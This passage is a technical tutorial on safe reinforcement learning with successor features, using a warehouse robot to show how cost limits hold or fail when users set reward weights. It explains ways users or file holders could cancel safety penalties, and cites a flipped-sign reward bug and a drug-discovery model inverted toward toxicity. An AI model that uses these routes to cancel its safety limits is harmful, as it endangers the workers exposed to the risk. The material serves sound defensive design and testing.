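The safe goal rate is stricter than a limit on expected cost, because the limit applies to each episode separately. An agent with a cost of 8 in half of its episodes and 1 in the rest meets an average limit of 5, but its safe goal rate can't exceed 50 percent. But the rate doesn't reflect how far an episode exceeds the limit, so costs of 6 and 600 count the same. In three rooms, SafeDSR had the best rate but an average cost of 26, more than five times the limit. A designer who uses this measure should also report the costs.

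### Adapting after the hazards move

SafeDSR is mainly meant to adapt when the cost changes. Girstl and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with a diamond-shaped hazard, then changed the hazard's shape and let the agent adapt in three stages, updating the reward and cost weights first, then $\lambda$, and finally the full network.

The cost weights are refitted before $\lambda$ is changed because $\lambda$ multiplies the cost they define. If forklifts have moved from the main corridor to the side aisles, raising $\lambda$ before refitting the weights makes the robot avoid the corridor even more strongly. The third stage is necessary because $\psi$ still predicts what the old policy would do. After the first two stages, the agent chooses each action as if it would follow the old policy from then on. If the predictions are exact, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that the resulting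 policy scores at least as well as the old one under the new weights, but it may be far from the best policy.

In the first test, a large square replaced the diamond and left only narrow safe routes along the top and bottom. The agent adapted its paths quickly, even when the experimenters had updated only the reward and cost weights. In the second test, they inverted the diamond. The agent then had to cross the area it had previously avoided and stay out of the area it had used, but it still found a way to the goal.

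An agent that has learned to avoid a region collects little data there, so its features may describe the region poorly. Refitting the cost weights can't fix this. For some agents, training the full network on the inverted layout made performance worse, which Girstl and colleagues attribute to poor features in the formerly hazardous area.

Training the feature network beforehand on random observations from the whole maze improved the results. These observations contained no information about how the agent moves, so in a warehouse they could be photographs of the empty building. With this pretraining, the agent tended to benefit from the final stage of training. A designer who expects hazards to move should collect such observations from the forbidden areas before freezing the features, which in these experiments happened after 50,000 steps.

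The evidence for adaptation is mostly visual. The researchers compare the agents' paths because the new layouts differ in difficulty, which makes rewards and safe goal rates hard to compare across layouts. Comparing the adapted agent with one trained from scratch on each new layout would show how much performance the adapted agent gives up.

These tests also used a simpler controller, which raised $\lambda$ by 0.01 after an episode over the limit and lowered it by 0.01 after any other episode. With these equal steps, $\lambda$ is steady when half of the episodes exceed the limit, whatever their average cost. More generally, if $\lambda$ rises by $u$ after a violation and falls by $v$ otherwise, it is steady when a share $v/(u+v)$ of episodes violates the limit. With $u = 0.09$ and $v = 0.01$, that share is one in ten. A designer can therefore choose the step sizes to target a frequency of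 violations, provided that the agent has a policy that achieves it.

### A new limit for the same task and cost

If only the limit changes, an agent with stored policies needs very little extra computation. The operator repeats SFT-CoP's third step with the new limit or calculates a new mixture. In the original parcel task, raising the limit from 4 to 6 changes the probability of drawing Fast from 3/7 to 5/7. The safety weight stays at 5/7, so a model that takes only that weight as input receives the same input for both limits.

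A designer can instead give the limit to the policy as an input. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents CCPO, a method for training a single policy $\pi(a|s,b)$ meant to work for limits it never encountered in training. One part of CCPO estimates values, and another trains the policy.

The first part writes the action values for reward and cost as products:

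$$Q_r(s,a\,|\,b) = u_r(s,a)\cdot z_r(b), \qquad Q_c(s,a\,|\,b) = u_c(s,a)\cdot z_c(b)$$

Successor features inspired this formula, and it resembles theirs, but the vectors $z_r$ and $z_c$ depend on the limit and don't contain reward or cost weights. An operator can therefore enter a new limit, but redefining the cost requires further training.

The theory assumes that $z_r$ and $z_c$ are close to polynomials in $b$, so that their values at a few training limits are enough to estimate their values at the limits in between. This is plausible for the delivery robot. As the limit rises from 1 to 8, the best mixture's forecast changes steadily from 5 deliveries and 1 unit of exposure to 10 deliveries and 8 units. But the forecast jumps when the safety weight $\lambda$ crosses 5/7, so a model that depends on the limit is easier to interpolate than one that depends on the safety weight.

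The second part first computes the best action probabilities for each sampled limit. It looks for a policy with more reward that satisfies the limit and stays close to the current policy. The solution is

$$q_b(a|s) \propto \pi(a|s,b)\,\exp\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a|b) - \lambda_b\,Q_c(s,a|b)}{\eta_b}\Big)$$

The algorithm finds the safety weight $\lambda_b$ and the temperature $\eta_b$ by solving a convex problem in those two variables. At the junction from the earlier example, the corridor yields 4 deliveries and 1 unit of exposure, and the side aisle yields 3 deliveries and half a unit. If both actions start out equally likely and $\eta_b = 1$, raising the safety weight from 1 to 3 lowers the corridor's probability from 0.62 to 0.38. The algorithm then trains the policy network to reproduce the action probabilities for all the sampled limits at once. After training, the operator only has to enter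 a limit.

Yao and colleagues collected training data at cost limits of 20, 40 and 60 and tested the policy at 13 limits from 10 to 70. In the tasks, simulated robots run between boundaries or move in circles inside a safe area. The excess in the table is the average amount by which an episode's cost exceeded the limit, with episodes within the limit counted as zero.

| Task | CCPO reward | CCPO excess | Reward of the safest competitor | Its excess |
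|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 711 | 0.59 | 763 | 2.81 |
| Car-Circle | 406 | 1.60 | 461 | 7.84 |
| Drone-Circle | 631 | 0.32 | 393 | 0.45 |
| Drone-Run | 459 | 0.23 | 356 | 8.66 |
| Ant-Run | 661 | 3.13 | 630 | 0.22 |

CCPO had the smallest excess on four of the five tasks. On Ant-Run, a competitor was much safer and earned only slightly less reward. On Drone-Circle, one competitor had a smaller excess than CCPO at the limits new to both, but it earned far less reward.

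Some competitors added the limit to the inputs of a standard constrained algorithm. Others trained a separate policy for each of the three training limits and averaged the actions of the nearest two. Averaging worked reasonably well for the ball and the car but poorly for the drone. It differs from picking one of the two policies at random, because if one policy steers a robot into the corridor and the other into the side aisle, the average may steer it into the shelf between them. Doubling the number of training limits to six reduced one such competitor's average excess on four tasks from 16.7 to 12.5, while CCPO's average excess was 0.7 with three limits.

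Both parts of CCPO contributed to these results, though not equally on every task. On Drone-Circle, the excess rose from 0.32 to 8.67 without the factored values and to 2.36 without the second part. On Ball-Circle, removing the factored values barely changed the excess.

Yao and colleagues also bound, with a chosen level of confidence, how far the cost can exceed a limit that wasn't used in training. The bound shrinks as the number of evenly spaced training limits grows, but it also depends on how well a polynomial describes the values, which a designer will rarely know. It's more practical to measure the excess at several intermediate limits and enter a lower limit to compensate. For example, if the robot usually exceeds its limit by 2, an operator who wants a cost of at most 40 can enter 38 and measure again.

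### Penalizing variance

The methods so far control an expected cost. In 2021 Gimelfarb and co-workers proposed risk-aware successor features, which penalize the variance of the return, so the designer sets a degree of risk aversion instead of a cost limit. Variance can be re-weighted in much the same way as an expected total. If $\Sigma^\pi$ is the covariance matrix of a policy's discounted feature totals, the variance of its return under the weighting $\mathbf{w}$ is $\mathbf{w}^\top\Sigma^\pi\mathbf{w}$. For the robot's two features, the agent also needs two variances and one covariance per policy.

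The difference between the two approaches is clearest with traps and prizes. Suppose that each unit of variance lowers the score by 2 points.

| Event | Expected value | Variance | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 0.1 every time | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Lose 2 with probability 5% | −0.1 | 0.19 | −0.48 |
| Win 1 with probability 5% | 0.05 | 0.0475 | −0.045 |

The penalty makes the agent avoid the unpredictable trap but adds nothing to the cost of the predictable one. It also turns the chance of a prize into a loss.

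Feng and colleagues compared the risk-aware method with SFT-CoP. The risk-aware agent went through predictable unsafe areas that SFT-CoP avoided, and it skipped objects that gave a reward only 5 percent of the time. When the traps became active at random, with a probability of 5 percent in Four-Room and 3.5 percent in Reacher, the two methods were about equally safe.

Variance can distinguish policies that have the same expected cost. The two policies in the earlier example of tail risk both average 4 units of exposure, but their variances are 0 and 144. A designer who worries about rare, very bad runs could apply a variance penalty to the cost features alone, so that uncertain rewards aren't penalized, and keep the limit on expected cost.

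### Matching the method to the change

| What changes | Suitable method | What the agent needs beforehand | What to check afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task, or the task and the cost | SFT-CoP | Stored policies, with at least one comfortably within the new limit | The measured cost of the GPI policy |
| The cost, while the agent can keep learning | SafeDSR | Features that also describe the areas the old cost ruled out | Average cost as well as the safe goal rate |
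| The limit, with stored policies available | A new mixture | Accurate cost forecasts for the policies in the mixture | Cost under each policy separately |
| The limit, with a single policy | CCPO | Training at several limits across the permitted range | Excess cost at limits between those used in training |
| Tolerance for unpredictable outcomes | Variance penalty | Covariances of the feature totals | Whether the agent gives up useful but uncertain rewards |

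An agent can also combine these methods. After its hazards have moved, it can fit new cost weights as SafeDSR does, estimate $\lambda$ from its stored policies as SFT-CoP does, and start work without retraining. If the estimate keeps rising, none of the stored policies meets the limit under the new cost. The operator then has to train another policy or keep the robot at its charging station until one is ready.

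## Which safety limits hold when users set the weights

The operators in the examples so far wanted to keep the robot's exposure within its limit, but users may have other priorities. A shift manager with a backlog of parcels wants more deliveries, and if the settings screen accepts any weights, the manager can get them by choosing weights that send the robot through forklift traffic. Whether a limit of 4 units of exposure holds depends on which numbers the user can change and how the system uses them.

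The table compares five designs under set-max selection, with all four policies stored. The user starts with the original task, then makes each delivery worth 2 points. In the last column, a delivery is worth 1 point again, but the user adds a point for each unit of exposure. Each cell gives the chosen policy and its expected exposure.

| Design | Original task | Delivery worth 2 points | 1 point per unit of exposure |
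|---|---|---|---|
| Free weights, user enters λ = 0 | Fast, 8 | Fast, 8 | Fast, 8 |
| λ locked at 1 | Cautious, 1 | Fast, 8 | Fast, 8 |
| λ locked at 10/3, task weights bounded | Cautious, 1 | Cautious, 1 | Not allowed |
| λ recomputed for each task | Fast or Cautious, 8 or 1 | Fast or Cautious, 8 or 1 | Fast or Cautious, 8 or 1 |
| Policies over the limit discarded, user enters λ = 0 | Middle, 4 | Middle, 4 | Middle, 4 |

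### Free weights

No limit holds if the user controls every weight. The agent selects Fast whenever the safety weight is below 5/7. The usual convention of non-negative weights that sum to one doesn't prevent this, because the user can still put all the weight on deliveries.

A negative safety weight rewards exposure, and the resulting harm depends on the design. Under set-max selection, the robot's exposure can't exceed 8 units, the level of its most exposed stored policy. GPI may combine the most dangerous parts of several policies, and a single model for all weightings may even contain a policy that seeks out forklifts. Rejecting negative weights therefore matters most in those two designs.

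### A locked safety weight

Suppose the designer fixes $\lambda$ at 1 and lets users choose only the task weights. Let $k$ be the points for a delivery and $h$ the points for a unit of exposure, so the weighting is $(k,\ h - \lambda)$. Dividing both entries by a positive $k$ doesn't change the ranking of the policies. The robot therefore behaves as if deliveries were worth 1 point and its safety weight were

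$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\lambda - h}{k}$$

Fast is the best policy whenever the effective safety weight is below 5/7. If the user doubles the value of a delivery, that weight drops to 0.5, and Fast scores 12, Middle 10 and Cautious 9. The ranking changes because the user rescales only the task reward, whereas rescaling the whole reward would leave it unchanged.

Adding points for exposure offsets the penalty. With $h = 1$ the effective penalty weight is zero, and with $h = 2$ it is −1. Users can do this because task and cost share one feature vector, so the task weights also have an entry for exposure.

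Users can also weaken the lock by accident. If someone enters the value of a delivery in cents instead of dollars, $k$ rises to 100 and the effective safety weight falls to 0.01. Users' ratings of past runs can also weaken the lock if the system fits the task weights to them. Busy runs produce both more deliveries and more exposure, so the regression may give exposure a positive weight.

Forcing $h$ to zero blocks only the most obvious way to cancel the exposure penalty. Suppose the feature vector also counts trips through the main corridor, and each trip adds about one unit of exposure. A user can then cancel the penalty by awarding a point per trip, without changing the weight on the exposure feature.

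### Bounds on the task weights

A lock can hold if the designer also limits the task weights and sets $\lambda$ high enough for the most demanding task within those limits. The sufficient safety weight derived earlier shows how high that is. With Cautious as the reference policy, the robot needs

$$\lambda \ \ge\ \frac{10k - 5k}{4 - 1} + h = \frac{5k}{3} + h$$

The term $h$ appears because points that users award for exposure cancel an equal part of the penalty. If users can award up to 2 points per delivery and none for exposure, the penalty weight needed is 10/3, as before. A weight of 1 is enough only up to 0.6 points per delivery, although set-max selection over the four stored policies would still choose Cautious up to 1.4 points.

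As before, the guarantee requires a stored policy comfortably within the limit and a margin for forecasting errors. It also assumes that the environment and the starting states haven't changed.

With several task features, the designer has to find the combination of task weights that requires the highest $\lambda$. Only the extremes of the permitted range need checking, by the same convexity argument that lets SFOLS train only at corners and extremes. If the task weights are non-negative and sum to one, each extreme puts all the weight on one feature. With ten task features, the designer therefore does ten calculations, and SFOLS trains policies for those ten weightings before any others.

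A locked penalty large enough for the most demanding user can make the robot useless to others. At $\lambda = 10/3$, Cautious scores −0.83 for a user who values each delivery at half a point, so the robot stays at its charging station. It makes deliveries only for users who value each one at more than 2/3 of a point. The system can avoid this by rescaling each user's task weights to a fixed total before it subtracts the penalty, so that doubling every task weight has no effect.

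The corridor feature is harder to deal with because the reward bound has to cover every possible policy, including one that circles the main corridor all shift. Suppose a delivery and a corridor trip are worth 1 point each, and no policy can earn more than 30 points. Cautious earns 6, from 5 deliveries and 1 trip, so the sufficient weight is $(30 - 6)/3 = 8$, or 7.5 with Idle as the reference. Idle is the best stored policy at both weights. The designer should therefore check how closely a feature follows exposure before letting users reward it.

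### Recomputing the safety weight

Instead of locking $\lambda$, the system can recompute it whenever the user changes the task, as SFT-CoP does with its stored forecasts. Fast and Cautious tie at

$$\lambda = \frac{5k}{7} + h$$

If the user doubles the value of a delivery, the estimate rises from 5/7 to 10/7. If the user instead adds a point for exposure, it rises from 5/7 to 12/7. In both cases the new penalty cancels the change, so rescaling no longer helps the user.

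The system must prevent users from changing the cost weights and the cost limit. If a user halves the cost weight on exposure, Fast's cost falls from 8 to 4 and appears to meet the limit. This can also happen without anyone editing the weights or the limit. Feng and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't know the cost function and learns it from the signals it observes. If those signals come from users' reports, a user who reports only half of the hazards halves the fitted cost.

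Forecasting errors have a similar effect. If the model predicts 4 units of exposure for Fast instead of 8, the estimated safety weight falls to zero and the robot follows Fast.

If no stored policy meets the limit, the estimate of $\lambda$ never converges, as in the previous section. The system needs an automatic rule for this case, such as rejecting the task and keeping the robot at its station.

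The tie between Fast and Cautious also remains, so a rounding error can determine whether exposure is 8 units or 1. If a user rewards only exposure, with $k = 0$ and $h = 1$, the correct safety weight is 1, the weighting becomes $(0, 0)$, and every policy has the same score. To meet the limit reliably, the system has to check each policy's exposure as well as its score.

### Discarding policies before weighing them

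The most direct solution is to apply the cost limit $b$ before the user's weights. The designer computes $\psi^\pi \cdot \mathbf{w}_c$ for every stored policy and discards any policy whose value exceeds $b$. The user's weights then determine which remaining policy ranks highest, and the robot follows that policy for the whole episode.

A limit of 4 removes Fast from the list and leaves Middle, Cautious and Idle. A user who cares only about deliveries gets Middle, with 7 deliveries and 4 units of exposure. No weighting can produce more exposure than that, because the robot can only follow a policy on the list. Negative safety weights, huge task weights and points for exposure only change how the policies on the list are ranked.

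Users can still choose among three policies by setting the safety weight. Middle is best for weights from zero to 2/3, Cautious from 2/3 to 5, and Idle above 5. Users can therefore choose less exposure than the limit permits, but not more.

The result depends on which policies the designer stored. The SFOLS set lacks Middle, so after filtering, Cautious is the only policy left that makes deliveries, and the robot makes 5 instead of 7. If the limit applies only to average exposure, the designer can add the earlier mixture of Fast and Cautious to the list as a single entry.

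A better approach is to impose the limit while building the set. In each training run, SFOLS can look for the best policy within the limit instead of the best policy overall. The corner-weight argument still holds, because the best score within a fixed group of policies is also the highest of many straight lines. With the robot's four policies, training for deliveries alone now produces Middle, training for exposure alone produces Idle, and training at the corner between them, $\lambda = 1.75$, produces Cautious. The finished set contains a best permitted policy for every allowed weighting. Alegre and colleagues didn't test this variant, and it needs a training method that reliably meets the limit.

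The filter is only as accurate as its cost estimates. Middle's expected exposure is exactly at the limit, so if that estimate is even slightly low, the robot exceeds the limit. A designer who requires a margin of half a unit would have to discard Middle or train a similar policy with an exposure of 3.5.

### How switching can break the filter

The filter's guarantee applies to policies that the agent follows from start to finish. If the agent instead runs GPI over the permitted policies, it can combine the risky parts of each, as the two-room example showed.

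A user can cause the same problem by changing the weights mid-episode. Suppose Middle uses the main corridor in the morning, with 3 units of exposure before noon and 1 after. Another permitted policy, Late, has 1 unit before noon and 3 after. Switching from Middle to Late at noon results in 6 units of exposure, although neither policy exceeds 4 on its own.

The simplest remedy is to apply new weights only at the start of the next episode. If users need to switch sooner, the system can allow a change from policy $i$ to policy $j$ in state $s$ only when

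$$\psi^{j}(s)\cdot\mathbf{w}_c \ \le\ \psi^{i}(s)\cdot\mathbf{w}_c$$

where $\psi^{j}(s)$ is the forecast for following policy $j$ from state $s$ on. The exposure already incurred is the same either way, so the switch can't raise the expected total. At noon, the system would reject Late, which has 3 units to come, but accept Cautious if its forecast for the afternoon is half a unit. The rule is stricter than necessary because it never lets the user spend exposure saved earlier in the episode.

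Users may also be able to choose where and how often episodes begin. Middle's exposure of 4 is an average over starting states, and it might be 2 from a quiet loading dock and 6 from a busy one. A user who always starts the robot at the busy dock would get 6, so the system should filter with the forecast for the actual starting state. It should also count exposure over a period that the user can't reset, such as a calendar day, or each restart will give the user another allowance of 4 units.

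### Ranking safety before the task

Lexicographic ordering ranks policies by the most important objective and uses the next objective only to break ties. If exposure comes first, the robot always follows Idle, the only policy with zero exposure, however many deliveries the others make. With these four policies and 1 point per delivery, any safety weight above 5 also makes the robot choose Idle. A user can undo that weight by raising the value of a delivery, but this doesn't change the lexicographic ordering.

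A threshold makes the ordering less extreme. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, an article on AI safety, lists this among the ways to combine objectives and describes an agent that reaches a minimum level on one objective and then maximizes another. For the robot, all policies with at most 4 units of exposure count as equally safe, so it chooses the one with the most deliveries. This is Middle, which filtering with a safety weight of zero also selects.

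Filtering and thresholded ordering differ when no policy meets the limit. Filtering leaves no policy to choose from, while a thresholded ordering can fall back on the policy with the least exposure. This fallback is sensible if stopping is also dangerous, as it might be for a robot blocking a fire exit. If several limits conflict, the ordering also determines in advance which one the robot should break. A designer who prefers the robot to stop should specify that, because otherwise the fallback will run a policy that exceeds a limit.

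An agent that applies the threshold afresh in every state again has to subtract the cost so far from the limit.

### Filtering individual actions

An action filter removes dangerous actions before the agent compares scores. If $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions permitted in state $s$, the agent chooses

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot\mathbf{w}$$

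The user's weights affect only the choice among permitted actions. The filter can therefore enforce a rule at every step, under both set-max selection and GPI, as long as the designer defines the permitted actions without using the learned scores.

For example, the designer could require that the robot always be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle. At speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a_b$, the stopping distance is $v^2/(2a_b)$, so a robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre. The filter blocks any action that would leave the robot less clear distance than it needs to stop. The clear distance minus the stopping distance is a simple barrier function, a quantity that a controller keeps above zero to stay safe.

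This method's weakness is that it relies on a model of the environment. Feng and colleagues note that control methods based on barrier and Lyapunov functions often assume known dynamics, which makes them unsuitable for complex tasks where the dynamics are unknown. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking power, its stopping distance doubles from 1 metre to 2 metres, and a filter still set for 1 metre will allow collisions. The robot needs even more distance when forklifts are moving.

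The designer must also make sure that every state has at least one permitted action, and should train or re-evaluate the policies with the filter on. If the filter blocks Fast's usual route, Fast's forecast of 10 deliveries and 8 units of exposure no longer describes what the robot will do. If the designer learns all the stored policies and their forecasts with the filter on, the GPI theorem still applies, because the filtered environment is the same environment with fewer actions.

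An action filter doesn't limit total exposure, because a robot can drive past a hundred forklifts at a permitted distance and accumulate far more than 4 units. For the warehouse, the designer could use an action filter to prevent collisions and discard whole policies to limit total exposure.

### Users who hold the model

All these designs assume that users can change the agent only through a settings panel. Someone who holds the agent's files can change the cost limit, delete the filter or enter a different weighting. With successor features, the weights are separate from the learned forecasts, so a hostile operator can change them without retraining the agent, just as an honest one can.

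The designer can make misuse harder by leaving out policies that no user should run. If a copy of the robot's software contains only Middle, Cautious and Idle, its holder can't select Fast directly, though GPI could still combine the remaining policies in unsafe ways. A single model for all weightings is harder to restrict, because the designer can't delete one policy from a network as easily as from a list. It would be safer never to train the model on weightings that reward harm.

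A holder who can also retrain the agent isn't bound by any of these measures. Learned safety preferences can be fragile. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reward model (a network that scores outputs) on 1,000 harmful examples from one domain inverted its preferences in seven others. Limits on such a holder have to be enforced outside the software, for instance with a physical speed governor or control over who receives the files.

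Two documented cases show what a reversed objective can do, although neither involved successor features. The first was an accident. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to continue text in ways that people rated highly. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the text close to natural language, so the model kept writing fluently while training pushed it toward low ratings. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce only that, even from innocuous openings.

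The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt a production line, could have prevented this by letting any rater stop the training.

The delivery robot could have a similar error if two programmers use different sign conventions. If one stores exposure as a negative feature and the other subtracts $\lambda$ times that feature, the two minus signs turn the penalty into a reward, and a user who raises the safety weight increases that reward. Discarding policies over the limit doesn't help if the filter uses the same negative numbers, because every policy then appears to have a cost below 4. To catch the mistake, the software should check at start-up that Fast's predicted cost is higher than Idle's,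 and stop if it isn't.

The second reversal was deliberate and took place at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an AI drug discovery company that was examining how someone might misuse its technology. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), researchers changed a molecule generator to favor toxicity, and it produced designs for deadly compounds in under six hours. The model's ability to recognize harm became a way to seek it, and a feature for hazard exposure could be used the same way. Anyone who releases an agent with detailed safety features should therefore consider what it would do if their signs were reversed.

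### Should users set safety weights at all?

One argument for adjustable weights is that it is hard to choose a single fixed objective. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) point out that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for AI differ widely, but all require decisions that weigh several factors that may conflict. A single reward hides how the designer resolved those conflicts. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that an agent trained on a single reward depends heavily on that reward being accurate, and that recent studies suggest current ways of specifying rewards often produce errors. If the designer gave exposure too little weight, the operator of an agent with separate objectives can correct the mistake without retraining it from scratch.

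This is a strong argument for keeping the safety and task objectives separate, but filtering and thresholds also do that, so it doesn't show that the user should control the weight between them. In the warehouse, the manager benefits from extra deliveries, while the workers who walk the aisles bear the risk. A safety weight chosen by the manager reflects one person's preferences about that risk. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that when people hold different beliefs about value, the principles for AI should treat people fairly and command widespread support. By that standard, the workers should have a say in the limit.

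Supporters of fixed limits argue that a user can change the task without having to reconsider safety. Feng and colleagues choose constraints partly because they separate task goals from safety considerations, whereas methods that combine reward and risk in one number usually need careful design to balance them. A limit is also easier to inspect. A safety officer can compare a limit of 4 units of exposure with the robot's logs, but can't work out the exposure from a safety weight of 5/7 without also knowing the task weights and the stored policies.

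Critics can reply that a limit also involves a trade-off. At a limit of 4, allowing one more unit of exposure would gain the warehouse 5/7 of a delivery, so whoever chose 4 decided that the gain wasn't worth the added exposure. That judgment may be wrong or become outdated when the warehouse changes. A limit also gives the robot no reason to reduce exposure below 4, even where doing so would sacrifice almost no deliveries.

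These objections justify reviewing limits and letting users ask for more caution, but not letting every user exceed the limits. Discarding policies that exceed the limit before weighing the rest lets the people responsible for safety set the limit and the cost weights, after consulting those at risk, while users choose freely among the remaining policies. If an emergency justifies more exposure, for example to carry a defibrillator through a busy aisle, a supervisor can raise the limit for that trip under a separate permission, with a record of who raised it and when the old limit returns.

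## Testing an agent across its permitted weightings

Discarding policies that exceed the limit works only if the cost forecasts are accurate and the agent runs the policies the designer checked. The designer therefore has to test the finished agent before users can change the weighting, looking for any permitted weighting at which its cost exceeds the limit.

### Two common scores that can hide a breach

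Researchers usually judge a set of policies by its hypervolume and its average utility. For the robot, hypervolume is the area containing every combination of deliveries and exposure that is no better than some stored policy on either count, down to a chosen reference point. If the reference point is 0 deliveries and 10 units of exposure, Cautious covers 5 × 9 = 45. Middle adds 2 × 6 = 12, Fast adds 3 × 2 = 6 and Idle adds nothing, for a total of 63.

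Average utility is the best stored score at each of $M$ test weightings, averaged over those weightings:

$$U = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j$$

Suppose users may choose any safety weight from 0.7 to 2, and the exposure limit is 4. At a weight of 0.7, Fast scores 4.4 and Cautious scores 4.3, so the robot follows Fast and its exposure is twice the limit.

| Stored policies | Hypervolume | Average utility | Highest expected exposure |
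|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, Middle, Cautious, Idle | 63 | 3.65 | 8 |
| Middle, Cautious, Idle | 57 | 3.65 | 1 |

The set that breaches the limit has the larger hypervolume and the same average utility to two decimal places. Fast wins only below 5/7, about 1 percent of the permitted range. A test with 20 random weightings would miss that part 80 percent of the time. A test with 64, the number Alegre and colleagues used, would still miss it about half the time.

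Hypervolume and average utility also measure what the policies could achieve, even if the agent picks the wrong one. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that takes the weights as an input with two agents that ignore them. In a multiplayer battle game, one of the agents that ignored the weights had a hypervolume of 1.33 and an average utility of 2.31, compared with 0.37 and 1.69 for the agent that took them as an input.

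One proposed test is the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its measured return. It equals 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher return, and −1 if it always brings a lower one. Over 30 weightings, the adjustable agent's correlations in Tetris were between 0.70 and 0.87. In the game Snake, one objective had a correlation of −0.66, so giving it more weight tended to reduce its return.

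For the robot, the correlation between the safety weight and measured exposure should be negative. A positive value suggests a sign error. But a strong negative correlation doesn't show that exposure stays within the limit of 4 units. If exposure falls steadily from 12 to 6 units as the weight rises, the correlation is perfect, but exposure is always above the limit.

### The test procedure

1. Write down the permitted range of every weight that users can change, the cost limit, the starting states and the length of an episode. State whether the limit applies to the average cost or to each episode.
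2. Choose test weightings at the extremes of the range and on both sides of each corner weight. Add rescaled weights, reversed signs and random draws.
3. Run the agent exactly as users will run it, including its GPI step, action filter and run-time controller. Switch off random exploration unless the agent will also explore in use.
4. Record the predicted cost at the start of each episode and the realised cost at the end.
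5. For each weighting, report the average cost and the share of episodes over the limit as two separate numbers.

With all four policies stored and set-max selection, the robot's test could begin like this:

| Test weighting | Reason for including it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.7 | Lowest permitted weight, just below the corner | Fast, exposure 8: breach |
| λ = 0.72 | Just above the corner at 5/7 | Cautious, exposure 1 |
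| λ = 2 | Highest permitted weight | Cautious, exposure 1 |
| λ = 1, delivery worth 2 points | Rescaled task weights | Refused or scaled back; otherwise Fast |
| λ = −1 | Reversed sign | Refused; otherwise Fast |
| Random draws from 0.7 to 2 | Errors nobody anticipated | Almost always Cautious |

A single model for all weightings has no list of stored policies from which to calculate the corners. The designer can instead raise the safety weight in small steps and add test points wherever the measured cost jumps. This becomes harder with more objectives. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026), a study of agents whose preferences and cost limits drift, used 201 test preferences for two objectives but only 32 for nine. Testing each of the nine objectives alone would use more than a quarter of those 32.

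The predicted and realised costs must use the same discounting. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, defines the limit on discounted cost but reports undiscounted totals. The difference can be large. An undiscounted cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps is only about 2.5 when discounted at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Two policies can have the same average exposure but exceed the limit in different shares of their episodes. The riskier policy in the earlier tail-risk example, which has 40 units of exposure in one run out of ten, meets an average limit of 4 but exceeds 4 units in 10 percent of its episodes. A policy whose exposure varies evenly around 4 also meets the average limit but exceeds 4 units in about half of its episodes. A designer who wants to prevent bad individual runs should therefore set a separate episode limit, such as 10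 units.

The safe goal rate also falls when the agent stays within the limit but fails to reach the goal, so it isn't a substitute for this share.

### Reading the worst cost from a stored set

If the agent uses set-max selection, the designer can cover the whole permitted range without sampling it. The agent follows only policies that win at some permitted weighting, so its worst expected cost is the highest cost among those winners. For the robot:

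| Permitted safety weights | Policies that win somewhere | Worst expected exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Fast, Cautious | 8 |
| 0.7 to 2 | Fast, Cautious | 8 |
| 0.75 to 2 | Cautious | 1 |
| 0.75 to 6 | Cautious, Idle | 1 |
| 0 to 2, after discarding Fast | Middle, Cautious | 4 |

Raising the minimum safety weight from 0.7 to 0.75 removes Fast from the winners and lowers the worst exposure from 8 to 1.

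With more weights, a linear program can check each policy $i$ by looking for a permitted weighting $\mathbf{w} \in \mathcal{W}$ that satisfies

$$(\psi^{\pi_i} - \psi^{\pi_j})\cdot\mathbf{w} \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every stored policy } j$$

If such a weighting exists, policy $i$ can win or tie. The designer should count ties, because a rounding error could decide them. This test works when the permitted weightings form a region with flat sides, such as one defined by a range for each weight.

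The designer should use the agent's own forecasts to find which policies the agent will choose, even if those forecasts are wrong, because the agent chooses by them. The designer should take the costs from measured runs. If the agent uses a different forecast for each starting state, the designer has to repeat the check for each state.

The check doesn't cover agents that use GPI or a single model for all weightings. Those agents need tests at many individual weightings.

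### How many episodes to run

Suppose an agent breaches the episode limit with probability $p$, independently in each episode. The chance of no breach in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 percent, this chance is 4.9 percent after 300 episodes. So 300 episodes without a breach support, with 95 percent confidence, a breach rate below about 1 percent, but they don't show that the rate is zero.

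If the designer tests 20 weightings and wants a separate bound for each, the risk of error adds up. Suppose all 20 have breach rates just above 1 percent. Each has about a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 300 episodes, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. To keep the total risk at 5 percent, the designer can allow each weighting a risk of $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. The required number of episodes is then

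$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.0025}{\ln 0.99} \approx 596.1$$

or about 600 per weighting.

| Breach rate to rule out | Episodes for one weighting | Episodes for each of 20 weightings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |

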